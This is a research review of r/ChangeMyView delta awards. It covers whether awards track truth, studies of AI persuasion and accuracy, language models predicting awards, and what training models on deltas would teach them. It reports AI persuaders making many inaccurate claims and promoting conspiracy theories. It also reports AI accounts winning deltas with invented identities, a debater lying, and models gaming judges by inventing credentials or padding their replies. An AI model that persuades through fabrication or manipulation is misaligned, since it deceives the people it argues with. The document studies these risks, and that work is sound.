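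The negative coefficient for logic and evidence is weaker still. With ten strategies tested at once, a common correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. Conceding, empathy, challenging and deflecting meet that threshold, but logic and evidence, with a p-value of 0.029, does not. Freeborn and colleagues also acknowledge that this category may include comments that mention evidence without using it well.

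By contrast, Tan and colleagues found more links in winning replies, and *Characteristics of persuasive deltaboard members on Reddit’s r/ChangeMyView* found that the forum's all-time top persuaders were more likely to cite external evidence than equally active users. The result for challenging assumptions is also hard to interpret, because the category includes both pointing out flaws and dismissing arguments. Posters may have been reacting to a dismissive tone rather than to criticism itself.

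### Stories and awards

In *ARGUS* (February 2026), Nabhani and colleagues asked whether comments that tell stories win more deltas. Seven students labeled 620 posts and comments, and the researchers trained a model on the labels to score how story-like a text is. On comments it hadn't seen, the model matched the students' majority judgment 88% of the time. The researchers then applied it to 963,253 comments, adjusting for length and for differences between individual commenters and posters.

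An increase of one standard deviation in the story score was associated with 1.57 times the odds of a delta. For an otherwise average comment, that would raise the chance from about 0.35% to 0.55%. When comments were divided into stories and non-stories, the stories had 1.86 times the odds of a delta.

The researchers also scored individual storytelling features. Curiosity, the reader's desire to know more about past events, had the strongest association, at 1.82 times the odds per standard deviation. Suspense came next at 1.16, while clear characters or a clear sequence of events made little difference. Surprise was associated with slightly lower odds (0.89) when measured by degree, but higher odds (1.51) when recorded only as present or absent. This reversal is a reason not to rely too heavily on the results for individual features.

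Nabhani and colleagues acknowledge that two earlier studies of the forum, one of them their own, found weaker or more limited effects. They note that the earlier work used a different model to detect stories and that one of the two studies recorded only whether a story was present. That yes-or-no measure can't fully explain the difference, because Nabhani and colleagues also found a strong association when they used one.

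The choice of comments may matter more, because the 963,253 comments come from all levels of the discussion and include short replies and side conversations, which rarely contain stories or win deltas. Stories may therefore seem more persuasive partly because they appear more often in serious attempts at persuasion than in casual remarks. Adjusting for length removes only some of this effect. Comparing root-level comments on the same post would be more informative.

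Even a reliable association would not show why posters award deltas. A personal story, like the one in the "be yourself" thread, can change what someone believes, but a poster may also give it a delta because they enjoyed it or felt the commenter had shared something private. Either reason would produce the same odds ratio, so distinguishing them would require a separate measure of the poster's belief.

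## Whether awards say anything about truth

Even if a delta accurately records that a poster changed their mind, it may not be evidence that the new view is truer than the old one. Anyone who treats awards as a sign of truth has to show that correct arguments persuade posters on this forum more often than incorrect ones do.

### Why true replies might win more often

Posters on ChangeMyView have good reason to weigh a reply carefully, since they have accepted that they may be wrong and must explain any award. They also know why they hold their view, so they should notice when a reply doesn't address their reasons.

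The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber give a more general reason for optimism. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), they ask why reasoning so often leads people into error if it exists to improve knowledge, and hypothesize that people reason in order to argue. Reasoning helps them devise persuasive arguments and evaluate the arguments they hear, which is useful to a species that depends on communication and is vulnerable to misinformation. If this hypothesis is right, a poster answering a stranger's objections is using reasoning for its proper purpose, and may judge the issue better than the same person thinking alone.

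Other users can help, since anyone who knows that a challenger's claim is false can reply and say so. The best evidence that rivals help comes from experiments on AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used questions from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test based on long texts. At least on these questions, models had higher Elo ratings, a measure of strength borrowed from chess, when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was greater for stronger debaters. Judges also became more accurate as the researchers optimized the debaters to win.

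Opponents don't always help the correct answer win, though. In one debate from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), about two characters in a science fiction story, the debater arguing for the correct answer lied about the text. The opponent pointed out the lie, and the correct answer lost.

### Why they might not

Unlike in these debates, only the poster on ChangeMyView is responsible for defending the original view, because direct replies must challenge the post.

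That makes a thread partly resemble consultancy, a setup in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer and the judge hears no opponent. In the QuALITY experiments, judges did worse with consultancy than with debate. Optimizing the advisers to be persuasive helped those defending incorrect answers more than those defending correct ones.

Because direct replies must challenge the poster's view, awards can go to arguments for false conclusions when the poster is right. If someone correctly believes that the moon landings happened, a challenger might fairly correct a detail, but an award for reversing the view would mark a move away from the truth. Awards can therefore favor true conclusions only if enough posters start out wrong.

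Posters also don't need to know much about their subject. The poster who dismissed DNA tests gave a delta for an explanation of how DNA mutates, and may have had no way to check it. DeltaBot confirms the award but doesn't check the facts in the argument. Some of the Zurich team's AI accounts later won deltas while claiming invented identities.

Mercier and Sperber's theory also gives reason for pessimism. They argue that people who reason to defend an opinion can keep mistaken beliefs alive, and that reasoning favors decisions that are easy to justify but not necessarily better. Posters have to justify every delta in writing, which may favor comments that make a change of view easy to explain.

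Many posts concern values or policy, where there is no agreed test of correctness. *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (2022) describes topics ranging from political policy to the existence of God. In one thread, a poster gave a delta to a reply that questioned whether anyone could clearly define "large". That may be a good objection, but a fact-checker couldn't mark it true or false.

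It is uncertain whether an award for such a reply even indicates argument quality. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) found that models were more persuasive when defending positions they already favored, but could produce better arguments when defending the opposite position.

### The odds that an awarded reply is true

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, propose measuring the quality of a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. A similar standard works for deltas. An award is evidence of truth only if true replies win more often than false ones, and the strength of the evidence depends on how much more often:

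odds that an awarded reply is true = odds before the award × (award rate of true replies ÷ award rate of false replies)

The fraction in parentheses is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, an award does not change the odds. If it is below 1, an award is evidence that the reply is false.

In an invented example, 1,000 root-level comments are true and 1,000 are false. If 4% of the true ones and 2% of the false ones win a delta, 40 of the 60 awards go to true comments, so an awarded comment is 67% likely to be true, up from 50%. The lack of an award is very weak evidence that a comment is false, because 960 of the 1,940 comments without one (49.5%) are true.

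Now suppose a skilled writer rewrites all 2,000 comments, keeping their claims the same, and the award rates rise to 18% and 17%.

| Invented example | Ordinary writers | Skilled writer |
|---|---|---|
| Award rate of true comments | 4% | 18% |
| Award rate of false comments | 2% | 17% |
| Likelihood ratio | 2.00 | 1.06 |
| Awards for true comments | 40 | 180 |
| Awards for false comments | 20 | 170 |
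| Chance that an awarded comment is true | 67% | 51% |

There are almost six times as many awards, and true comments still win them slightly more often than false ones. But an award is now almost no help in telling whether a comment is true. Someone who looked only at the number of deltas would think the arguments had improved greatly.

This can happen even if the writer is no better at defending falsehoods than truths. If good writing added 15 percentage points to both original rates, they would be 19% and 17%, and an awarded comment would be 53% likely to be true. Charm, a good story or effort could have the same effect if posters reward it whether or not the comment is correct.

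Skill can also make awards more informative. If it raised the award rates to 18% for true comments and 6% for false ones, an awarded comment would be 75% likely to be true. The QuALITY debates give some reason to hope for this, since stronger debaters gained more from having the correct answer. The consultancy result suggests the opposite. The overall award rate could rise in either case, so we need to know the rates for true and false comments separately.

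Most awarded comments could be true even if awards barely tracked truth. If 80% of all comments were true, then at the skilled writer's rates 81% of awarded comments would be true, only one percentage point more.

### Persuasion and accuracy in AI systems

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study of how persuasiveness and accuracy are related in AI systems. Across three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. The experiments ran between December 2024 and May 2025, according to the preprint.

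Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to ten turns. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing participants' average final agreement with that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They also used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and counted any claim scoring above 50 as accurate. On a sample of claims, the model's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

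Overall, 81% of the models' claims were judged accurate, but several things that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Of eight prompting strategies, telling the model to use facts and evidence shifted opinions most, by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for simply telling it to be persuasive. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, only 62% of claims were judged accurate under the facts-and-evidence prompt, compared with 78% under the other prompts.

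The table gives the effects of other changes to the models, in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| A second model picks the reply it predicts will be most persuasive (open-source models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Further training on about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations (same models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
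| Llama 3.1 405B told to use fabricated information | −0.73, not significant | −2.51 |

The second row is the closest to what the Zurich team did when it trained GPT-4o on comments that had won deltas, because in both cases the model learned to imitate past successes. The training in that row made the models more accurate but not noticeably more persuasive, while choosing replies for their predicted effect made them more persuasive but less accurate. Using deltas to choose among replies might therefore give a different result from using them as examples to copy, though nobody has shown that this pattern holds for deltas.

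The last row suggests that the false claims were a by-product. Telling the model to make things up didn't help it persuade, and after accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no evidence that more false claims went with more persuasion. The models persuaded people by making many claims, some of which were wrong. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, the AI made an estimated 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

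This study can't provide the two rates in the formula, because most political positions aren't simply true or false. But it suggests that the likelihood ratio could fall toward 1 if people respond to the number of claims and can't tell which are wrong, because accurate and inaccurate arguments would then succeed about equally often.

A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), examined whether people can tell when a persuader's claims are inaccurate. It compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters, in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems beat the debaters by 4.6 points on average. The inaccuracy of a persuader's claims barely correlated (r = 0.05) with whether the listener thought the persuader had "lied or made things up". Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated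 with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Thirteen averages are too few to put much weight on that gap. These were also live chats with a median length of 14 minutes, whereas a ChangeMyView poster can take an hour to look something up and might catch more errors.

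Newer results suggest that persuasive AI doesn't have to be inaccurate. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) gave the facts-and-evidence prompt to a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and had it talk with 1,500 UK adults. It made nearly three times as many claims per message as the average in the *Science* study, and the same checking procedure rated 95.7% of its 12,681 claims as accurate. Support for its position still rose by 12.6 points among participants who saw no disclosure about the chatbot. However, the researchers chose 60 issues on which people had been relatively easy to persuade, and they didn't test an older model alongside the new one, so they can't be certain that the model made the difference.

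### A direct test with conspiracy theories

To measure any advantage truth has in persuasion, researchers need the same persuader to argue for both true and false conclusions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a language model then argued either for it or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments false, so the model was usually arguing for the true conclusion when it argued against a theory.

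| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to argue accurately | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The true side had no significant advantage with the first two versions. Instructing the model to be accurate gave the true side a significant advantage, partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote.

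The average doesn't show that, in the first experiment, large shifts in belief were more common when the model argued for the true side and small shifts were more common when it argued for the false side. Among people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved at least 40 points toward the model's side, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. If a delta marked only shifts that large, the likelihood ratio would be about 2.3, and an award would raise the probability that the argued side is true from 50% to 70%. The forum's low threshold for a delta may therefore make awards less informative about truth. The researchers found the difference between large and small shifts after the fact, but it appeared again in their fourth experiment.

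That experiment also offers some support for awards. Participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after talking with one of four newer models, and said how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. None of the four models produced a statistically significant increase when told to argue for the theory. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. A delta is a public statement, so posters may hesitate to give one for a claim they doubt. But conspiracy theories carry a stigma that most opinions on ChangeMyView don't, so the effect could be much weaker there.

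The study also shows that true claims can support a false conclusion. In the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations whose claims were most accurate, belief in the theory still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments. The model could pick suggestive facts and leave out the context. A reply on ChangeMyView could likewise mislead the poster even if every claim in it passed a fact-check.

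### What a fact-check of awards would need

No known study has compared the factual accuracy of awarded and unawarded comments on ChangeMyView. It is therefore unknown how often true and false replies win awards, whether written by people or AI systems.

Such a study would have to start with posts that make checkable claims, and judge the accuracy of a reply's claims separately from the truth of its conclusion. Matched pairs would work well for testing claims but poorly for testing conclusions, because both replies in a pair argue against the same view. To test conclusions, researchers would need to compare how often posters change their minds when their view is false and when it is true.

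Only about ten of 1,000 comments sampled at random from the collection behind *The language of opinion change on social media* would have won a delta, so sampling awarded and unawarded comments separately would be more efficient. In the invented example, 67% of awarded comments by ordinary writers are true, compared with 49.5% of the others. About 125 comments of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. For the skilled writer, the figures are 51.4% and 49.7%, so the study would need about 13,000 of each. A small study could therefore detect a strong link between awards and truth, but it couldn't distinguish a weak link from none.

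The checkers shouldn't know which comments won. Several of them should judge each claim, because even experts disagree. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, experts verifying claims had an agreement score of only 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. AI judges were better at confirming supported claims than at identifying false ones. Such errors would obscure a real effect. If checkers mislabeled a fifth of the comments at random, the 67% in the example would appear as 60%.

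Misleading statements are even harder to identify than false ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human and AI persuaders tried to steer people toward wrong answers, and raters agreed less about which statements were misleading than about anything else they labeled. But only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements without any false ones. If the same were true on ChangeMyView, a check for false statements would catch most deceptive comments, though the conspiracy experiments suggest it would miss some persuasive ones.

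Researchers would also need to estimate the likelihood ratio separately for newcomers, regular winners on the deltaboard and AI systems, because a ratio measured on ordinary users may not hold for a writer who wins several times as often.

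## How well models predict awards, and what they learn from them

Three studies from 2026 tested whether large language models could tell which of two replies to a post had won an award, or gave them a similar task. All three used the threads that Tan and colleagues collected, and in each the models did only slightly better than chance. A good judge of arguments could pick the winner if awards depended only on the argument, but would do no better than chance if they depended only on the poster.

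When models predict awards incorrectly, either they misjudge what persuades people or the award depends on things about the poster that nobody could find in the text. Models could learn from awards if the fault is theirs, but if posters differ too much from one another, a large part of every label is noise.

### Eight models and 6,032 replies

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (August 2026), Chen, Chen and Li built 3,016 matched pairs of comments from 2,262 posts. Each winner was a root-level comment that had earned a delta without any further exchange, so the award belonged to that comment alone. They paired it with a randomly chosen root-level comment that had failed to earn a delta under the same post. They then gave a model one comment at a time and had it answer, as the original poster, whether the comment had changed its view.

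The researchers measured agreement between models and posters with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two judges would reach by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of replies on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if the yes answers of each were distributed at random among the replies. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Exactly half of these replies had won awards, so p_e is 0.5 regardless of a model's number of yes answers, and kappa equals twice the accuracy minus one.

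Kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. The models therefore misjudged about 41% to 46% of the replies, compared with about 50% for random guessing. They had similar error rates but made different mistakes.

| Model | Winning replies rejected | Losing replies accepted | All replies misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 62% | 27% | 44.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 43% | 44% | 43.5% |
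| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 16% | 75% | 45.6% |

Gemini accepted three-quarters of the losing replies. The instructions' definition of a changed view can't explain this, because it is stricter than the forum's.

A second experiment makes strictness an even less likely explanation. The researchers gave the same eight models the same replies, but asked them to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers. All eight became harder to convince. Gemini now rejected 76% of the winning replies and accepted only 17% of the losing ones, and its answers in the two experiments agreed on just 41% of replies. Yet its total error rose only from 45.6% to 46.8%. Making a model more or less strict trades one kind of error for the other, but doesn't help it tell winning replies from losing ones.

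Chen and colleagues suggest that role-play makes models more compliant because the challenger's argument is then addressed to them. People, by contrast, tend to think others are easier to persuade than they are themselves.

### Where models and posters part

The eight models agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with posters. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.190 to 0.548, while GPT-5.5's kappa with posters was 0.178. Seven of the eight models also gave the same verdict on at least 86% of replies between any two of three repeated runs, so their answers weren't random.

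This pattern doesn't by itself show that the models are wrong, because competent judges would also agree with each other and match the awards poorly if posters recognized good arguments only some of the time. The kinds of replies the models favored are more informative. The researchers related features of the posts and replies to the posters' awards, and separately to the models' answers. In the table, a number above 1 means that more of the feature went with higher odds of a yes.

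| Feature | Posters | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Reply contains a link | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Reply's vocabulary differs from the post's | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Confident words in the reply, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01, not significant |
| "We" and "our" in the reply | 1.03, not significant | 0.90 |
| "I" and "my" in the post | 0.99, not significant | 1.16 |
| Longer original post | 0.95 | 0.83 |

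Posters and models both favored long replies with links. But posters rewarded replies that used words that weren't in the post, as Tan and colleagues had also found, while the models favored replies that stayed close to the post. In the pair about speed limits, a judge with the models' preference would lean toward the losing reply, which kept to the poster's own term. Posters also responded to confident wording, which had no measurable effect on the models.

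The last two rows describe the post, and relying on these features could only hurt the models' accuracy. Each pair contains one winning and one losing reply to the same post, so exactly half the replies to long posts won, as did half the replies to short ones. A model that predicts failure more often when the post is long is therefore using a feature that can't identify the winner. For the same reason, the 0.95 for posters is poor evidence that longer posts are harder to overturn, although that is the study's interpretation. With this design, the 0.95 can arise only from the adjustment for the replies' own features.

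Another model, GPT-5.1, labeled each reply for three classical appeals: reason, emotion, and credibility (personal experience, expertise or a cited authority). Posters gave deltas to 42% of the replies that used emotion alone, and models accepted 24%. That gap is based on only about 60 replies, or 1.0% of the sample. Emotion alone also did rather badly with posters, since the average was 50%. Models favored appeals to credibility more than posters did. Posters gave deltas to 57% of the replies that combined all three appeals, and models accepted 66% on average.

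GPT-5.1 also sorted the posts by their central claim, classing 44.7% as judgments of value, 28.0% as claims of fact and 27.3% as proposals about policy. Models agreed with posters about equally often on all three, which is weak evidence against the idea that posters' personal values are the main obstacle. If models failed because they couldn't know what a poster cares about, they should have done better on claims of fact, which evidence can settle. But the categories are hard to apply, with two human annotators who sorted 100 posts agreeing at a kappa of only 0.450, so misclassified posts could have hidden a modest difference.

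### Asking in a better way

How researchers ask the question makes some difference. Labruna and colleagues (January 2026) first showed models both replies in a pair and asked which was more persuasive, but the models tended to choose the second. They then had five models score each reply separately from 1 to 10 and took the higher-scoring reply as the prediction. They tested several versions on the 807 later pairs.

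| What the model did | Accuracy across five models |
|---|---|
| Scored the reply without seeing the post | 53.8–56.7% |
| Scored the reply after reading the post | 59.0–62.0% |
| Analyzed six persuasion strategies, then averaged six scores | 60.6–62.8% |
| Same six scores, combined by a small trained network | 61.3–64.5% |

Every model improved by 2.8 to 6.0 percentage points when it could read the post. This is good evidence that an award depends partly on how a reply fits the view it argues against, and that ranking arguments in isolation could not fully predict awards.

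The six strategies were justification, simplification, distraction, attacks on reputation, manipulative wording and direct calls to act. For each, the model wrote a short analysis of the reply before giving a score. The network in the last row was trained on 2,746 pairs to decide how much each score should count. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 from 60.6% to 64.5%, the largest of the five gains and the only statistically significant one. In this best version, o3 did about equally well on posts about food, religion, economics and gender, although several of the weaker models had more trouble with economics and gender.

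*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, October 2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini by asking it directly which of two replies had won. It chose correctly in 56.9% of 800 pairs, while always picking the longer reply was right 59.3% of the time.

They then used the same model as a grader. In 6,000 comparisons of replies to different posts, it described in its own words how the two replies differed. A larger model sorted these descriptions into features, 29 of which concerned the reply, such as concrete illustrations, conceptual clarification and confrontational tone. GPT-5.4 mini rated each reply from 0 to 10 on every feature, and a simple regression fitted to 400 earlier pairs set the weight of each rating. Accuracy rose to 62.6%.

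The model could evidently identify much of what mattered to posters, but it weighted those features wrongly when it chose without the regression. Even a list of 16 features that the larger model drew up without seeing any threads reached 61.3% once the regression had set the weights. Features about evidence and cases were more strongly associated with awards than features about tone. The hand-built word counts from 2016, trained on the same 400 pairs, scored 63.8%, but the margins of error are more than three points either way, which is too wide to rank these methods.

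### Do models remember the winners?

Arnaudo and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5.4 mini had memorized which replies won. They took 1,600 replies, half of them winners, removed any wording that identified the forum, and asked the model whether each reply had changed the poster's view. Then they asked again about the same text, but named r/ChangeMyView and explained the delta. If the model had memorized the outcomes, its answers should be more accurate when the prompt identifies the source.

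The model was right 53.6% of the time whether or not it was given the forum's name. The difference was −0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.4 to +2.3). Naming the forum made the model predict an award somewhat more often, so it identified more of the winners but also mistook more losers for winners.

The comparison can't rule out memorization, because a model that had memorized a thread might recognize it from the wording and gain nothing from the name. The low score is stronger evidence against memorization, since a model that had memorized even a fifth of the outcomes and guessed the rest would be right 60% of the time. But this was a small model, and a larger one may have memorized more.

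### Poor judges or personal awards?

The models' limitations clearly explain some of the errors in predicting awards. The neural network that Hidey and McKeown trained in 2018 picked the winning root-level comment 69.0% of the time. It was tiny by today's standards, and its only advantage was that it had learned from thousands of awards. The text therefore contains more information about who won than GPT-5.4 mini used when asked directly. The regression on GPT-5.4 mini's own ratings also supports this conclusion.

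How much is left for the poster? A simplified calculation gives a rough idea. Suppose the winner of each pair depends on two things added together: the difference between the replies that a perfect judge could read in the text, and a difference that depends on the poster, the order of reading and luck. If both follow a bell curve, a judge who reads the text perfectly will be right a share *a* of the time, and the text's share of the total variation is

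share due to the text = sin²(π × (a − ½))

| Accuracy of a perfect judge of the text | Share due to the text |
|---|---|
| 57% | 5% |
| 64.5% | 19% |
| 69% | 32% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 100% | 100% |

If the 2018 network detected everything in the text that affects awards, the text would account for about a third of what decides a pair. That is a minimum, since a better judge might exceed the network's 69% accuracy. Modest accuracy needn't mean that awards are arbitrary. Even if the text accounted for two-thirds of the outcome, a perfect judge of the text would still get one pair in five wrong.

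Some of the remaining error comes from the labels. Chen and colleagues point out that a root-level comment they counted as a failure may have started an exchange that later persuaded the poster. A model that correctly predicted success for such a comment would be marked wrong.

Evidence about people's traits comes mostly from another site, debate.org, where two users argue over several rounds and other users vote. Durmus and Cardie (2019) collected 78,376 of its debates in *A Corpus for Modeling User and Language Effects in Argumentation*. Many users had listed their religion, politics, education and positions on 48 controversial topics in their profiles. Durmus and Cardie predicted the winner of 1,635 longer debates, each with at least five voters.

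| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always predicting the more common outcome | 57.2% |
| Length of the arguments | 58.5% |
| All language features | 60.3% |
| Debater's similarity to the voters | 62.5% |
| Debater's past share of wins | 65.8% |
| All information about users | 68.4% |
| Users and language together | 71.4% |

Information about the people was more useful for prediction than what they wrote. The most useful single item was the debater's record, which describes the writer, not the reader. Someone who usually wins may argue well in ways that the language features failed to capture, so this result doesn't by itself show that persuasion depends on the reader. The debater's similarity to the voters, which does bear on readers, added about five points to the baseline.

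The votes also differ from deltas in what they measure. Of the seven points a voter could award, three were for convincing arguments and the rest were for sources, conduct and spelling. Voters also weren't necessarily people whose own view was being challenged. The result makes it likely that readers favor debaters who resemble them, but it doesn't show how often this decides an award on ChangeMyView.

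A small result from Dönmez and Falenska suggests that prior beliefs affect judgments of ChangeMyView comments too. They showed crowdworkers 100 posts, each with two opposing replies, and asked them whether they agreed with each reply and which was more likely to change the poster's mind. In 42 cases, the workers agreed with one reply and not the other. In 37 of those, they also picked the reply they agreed with as more likely to change the poster's mind. The workers may have projected their own reaction onto the poster, or they may have agreed with the reply because it was better argued.

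Both replies in a matched pair address the same poster, so the poster's traits can help predict the winner only if different posters are persuaded by different things. For example, a hospital statistic might persuade a nurse but not a lawyer. To find such effects, a researcher needs information about the poster beyond the post.

The collection that Tan and colleagues released doesn't include posters' backgrounds, so the eight models in the August study had to judge without them. *Webis ChangeMyView Corpus 2020 (Webis-CMV-20)* (2020) supplies some of this information. It contains matched winning and losing comments and adds data on their authors' activity elsewhere on Reddit: the forums they used, the people, places and subjects they mentioned, and personality features estimated from their word choice.

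A fair test would have a model predict awards for the same pairs twice, once with the poster's history and once with another poster's history of the same length. If only the real history raised accuracy, some of the model's apparent errors would reflect the poster's personal taste. If neither history did, the missing information might still be something Reddit doesn't record, such as a conversation the poster had that morning.

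Trained methods do better on the same text, which is direct evidence that models judge badly. The evidence that awards are personal is more circumstantial. For example, crowdworkers in Hidey and McKeown's study matched the posters' awards only 54.8% of the time, about as often as an untrained model does. Both explanations are probably true, but training can fix only the models' poor judgment.

### From awards to training data

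The simplest way to train a model on awards is supervised fine-tuning. The developer takes an existing language model, shows it an original post and treats the awarded comment as the correct answer. Training adjusts the model to make each word of that comment more probable, by reducing

loss = −Σ log p(next word | post, words of the comment so far)

Like the Zurich team's training of GPT-4o, this method uses only awarded comments. Its weakness is that the model learns everything those comments tend to contain, including features that losing comments share. It will pick up Reddit slang and spelling mistakes as readily as the point that changed the poster's mind, because the training loss doesn't distinguish between them.

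Preference training uses the losers too. The developer gives the model matched pairs and trains it to assign a reward *r* to each reply, so that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A reply whose reward is one point higher than the other reply's should win about 73% of the time. Features that both replies share cancel out, so the reward reflects only the differences between winning and losing replies. The developer can then train a second model to write replies that earn a high reward, or have it write several replies and keep the one with the highest reward. Some methods train the writing model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward.

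Pairs of replies are better suited to training a reward model, but the model can still learn the wrong difference between them. Winning replies tend to be longer, so the reward model will probably favor length, and a language model trained with it may pad its replies. Cutting both replies in a pair to the same length before training would reduce the problem, but some of their content would be lost.

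Neither method separates the features that cause a comment to win an award from those that only correlate with winning. For instance, early challengers win more often, so a model may copy features that are common in early comments but did nothing to persuade anyone.

If awards depend heavily on each poster's personal taste, the training data will be noisy but still useful. One poster's odd preference has little effect on a model trained on thousands of awards, unless other posters share it. The model instead learns the average taste of the people who posted on the forum. A model that also reads the post could learn which kinds of reply suit which kinds of poster. It would then win more awards by adapting to each poster, even if its arguments were no better supported.

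### What a model picks up along with the argument

A model that imitates an honest comment can produce a false one. For example, a model trained to produce the comment that defended "be yourself" learns to answer such posts with personal stories about dating. The model has never been on a date, so any such story it writes is invented.

In the sample that Chen and colleagues labeled, at least 31% of root-level comments appealed to credibility. Some cited authorities, and others relied on the writer's own experience or profession. A model can honestly cite an authority if it gets the citation right, but it can't honestly appeal to personal experience or a profession.

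Dönmez and Falenska provide a baseline by studying what models write without training on awards. They gave Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo posts about social and political subjects, adding the line "You have one chance to change my view." They used classifiers to compare the models' replies with comments that had earned deltas. The classifiers detected nine social functions of language, such as conveying knowledge, expressing trust or pointing to something in common.

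Among human comments, two of these functions stood out. Comments that earned a delta had 84% higher odds of conveying knowledge than those that didn't, and 58% higher odds of expressing similarity, as in "I'm glad to know we agree on this." Compared with the awarded comments, the models' replies had 47% lower odds of conveying knowledge and 39% lower odds of expressing similarity, but about 6.5 times the odds of offering support. Nearly all of the models' replies also expressed trust, often by opening with phrases like "I understand your perspective."

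Training on awarded comments would presumably narrow these gaps. More knowledge could improve a model's arguments if the information is true, but more expressions of similarity would only make them more agreeable. A person who writes that they share the poster's worry can mean it, while a reader who believes the same sentence from a model has learned nothing about the issue. Awards could rise after training because of either change, so we can't tell from the number of awards which one occurred.

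When the crowdworkers compared GPT-3.5's replies with comments that had won deltas, the majority thought the model's reply more likely to change the poster's view in 83 of 100 cases. They agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement. But they were guessing how someone else would react, so the study leaves open whether the posters themselves would have liked the models' replies. All three models also date from 2023, and newer ones may write differently.

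The result does show that a developer can learn very different things from two sources of human feedback. Bystanders preferred the fluent, trusting reply, even over a comment that had persuaded the person it was written for. Companies have commonly trained chatbots on ratings from people with no particular stake in the subject, whereas a model trained on deltas would learn from people who had one.

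### What happens when a model picks the reply

Waiting for real posters to award deltas is slow, so a developer may use a model judge to choose among candidate replies. The judge's errors then matter more than its accuracy suggests, because picking the highest-scoring replies favors any features that raise the judge's scores, including ones posters don't care about.

Under the same assumptions as the bell-curve calculation, a judge who is right about a share *a* of pairs gives scores that correlate with the poster's reaction at sin(π × (a − ½)). That is 0.22 for a judge with 57% accuracy and 0.56 for one with 69%. If 69% is the highest accuracy possible from the text, the weaker judge's scores correlate at 0.22 ÷ 0.56, or 0.39, with the part of persuasiveness that the text contains. The rest of its score reflects its own preferences.

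Now let the judge choose the best of 16 replies. The top score among 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so

gain in what posters reward = 0.39 × 1.77 ≈ 0.7 standard deviations

gain in what only the judge likes = √(1 − 0.39²) × 1.77 ≈ 1.6 standard deviations

The chosen reply is more persuasive than a typical one, but its gain in persuasiveness is less than half as large as its shift in a direction that posters are indifferent to. The imbalance is worse if a perfect judge of the text could do better than 69%.

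The eight models repeated their verdicts from run to run and shared many of them with each other, so their errors weren't random. Random errors would do less harm, since they would push different replies in different directions. Judging by the models' preferences, a system that relied on one of them as a judge would drift toward replies that echo the post, avoid "we" and display credentials. The last preference is the most worrying because a language model can easily invent credentials.

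The scoring method also affects the results. Judges that compare two replies side by side may favor the second, but asking in both orders and averaging the answers, as Arnaudo and colleagues did, largely removes that bias. Three of the six strategies that Labruna and colleagues used are distraction, attacks on reputation and manipulative wording. If scores for all six were averaged, a reply could raise its average by using these three in a way the judge found effective.

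Using a second model to check the first one's choices offers limited protection. Models agree with each other more than with posters, so the second will tend to rate the same replies highly for the same reasons, and the system will look more persuasive than it is. A judge trained on deltas should match posters' preferences more closely, but it will also overrate a good story, as they do, and it can't check whether the story is true any better than they could.

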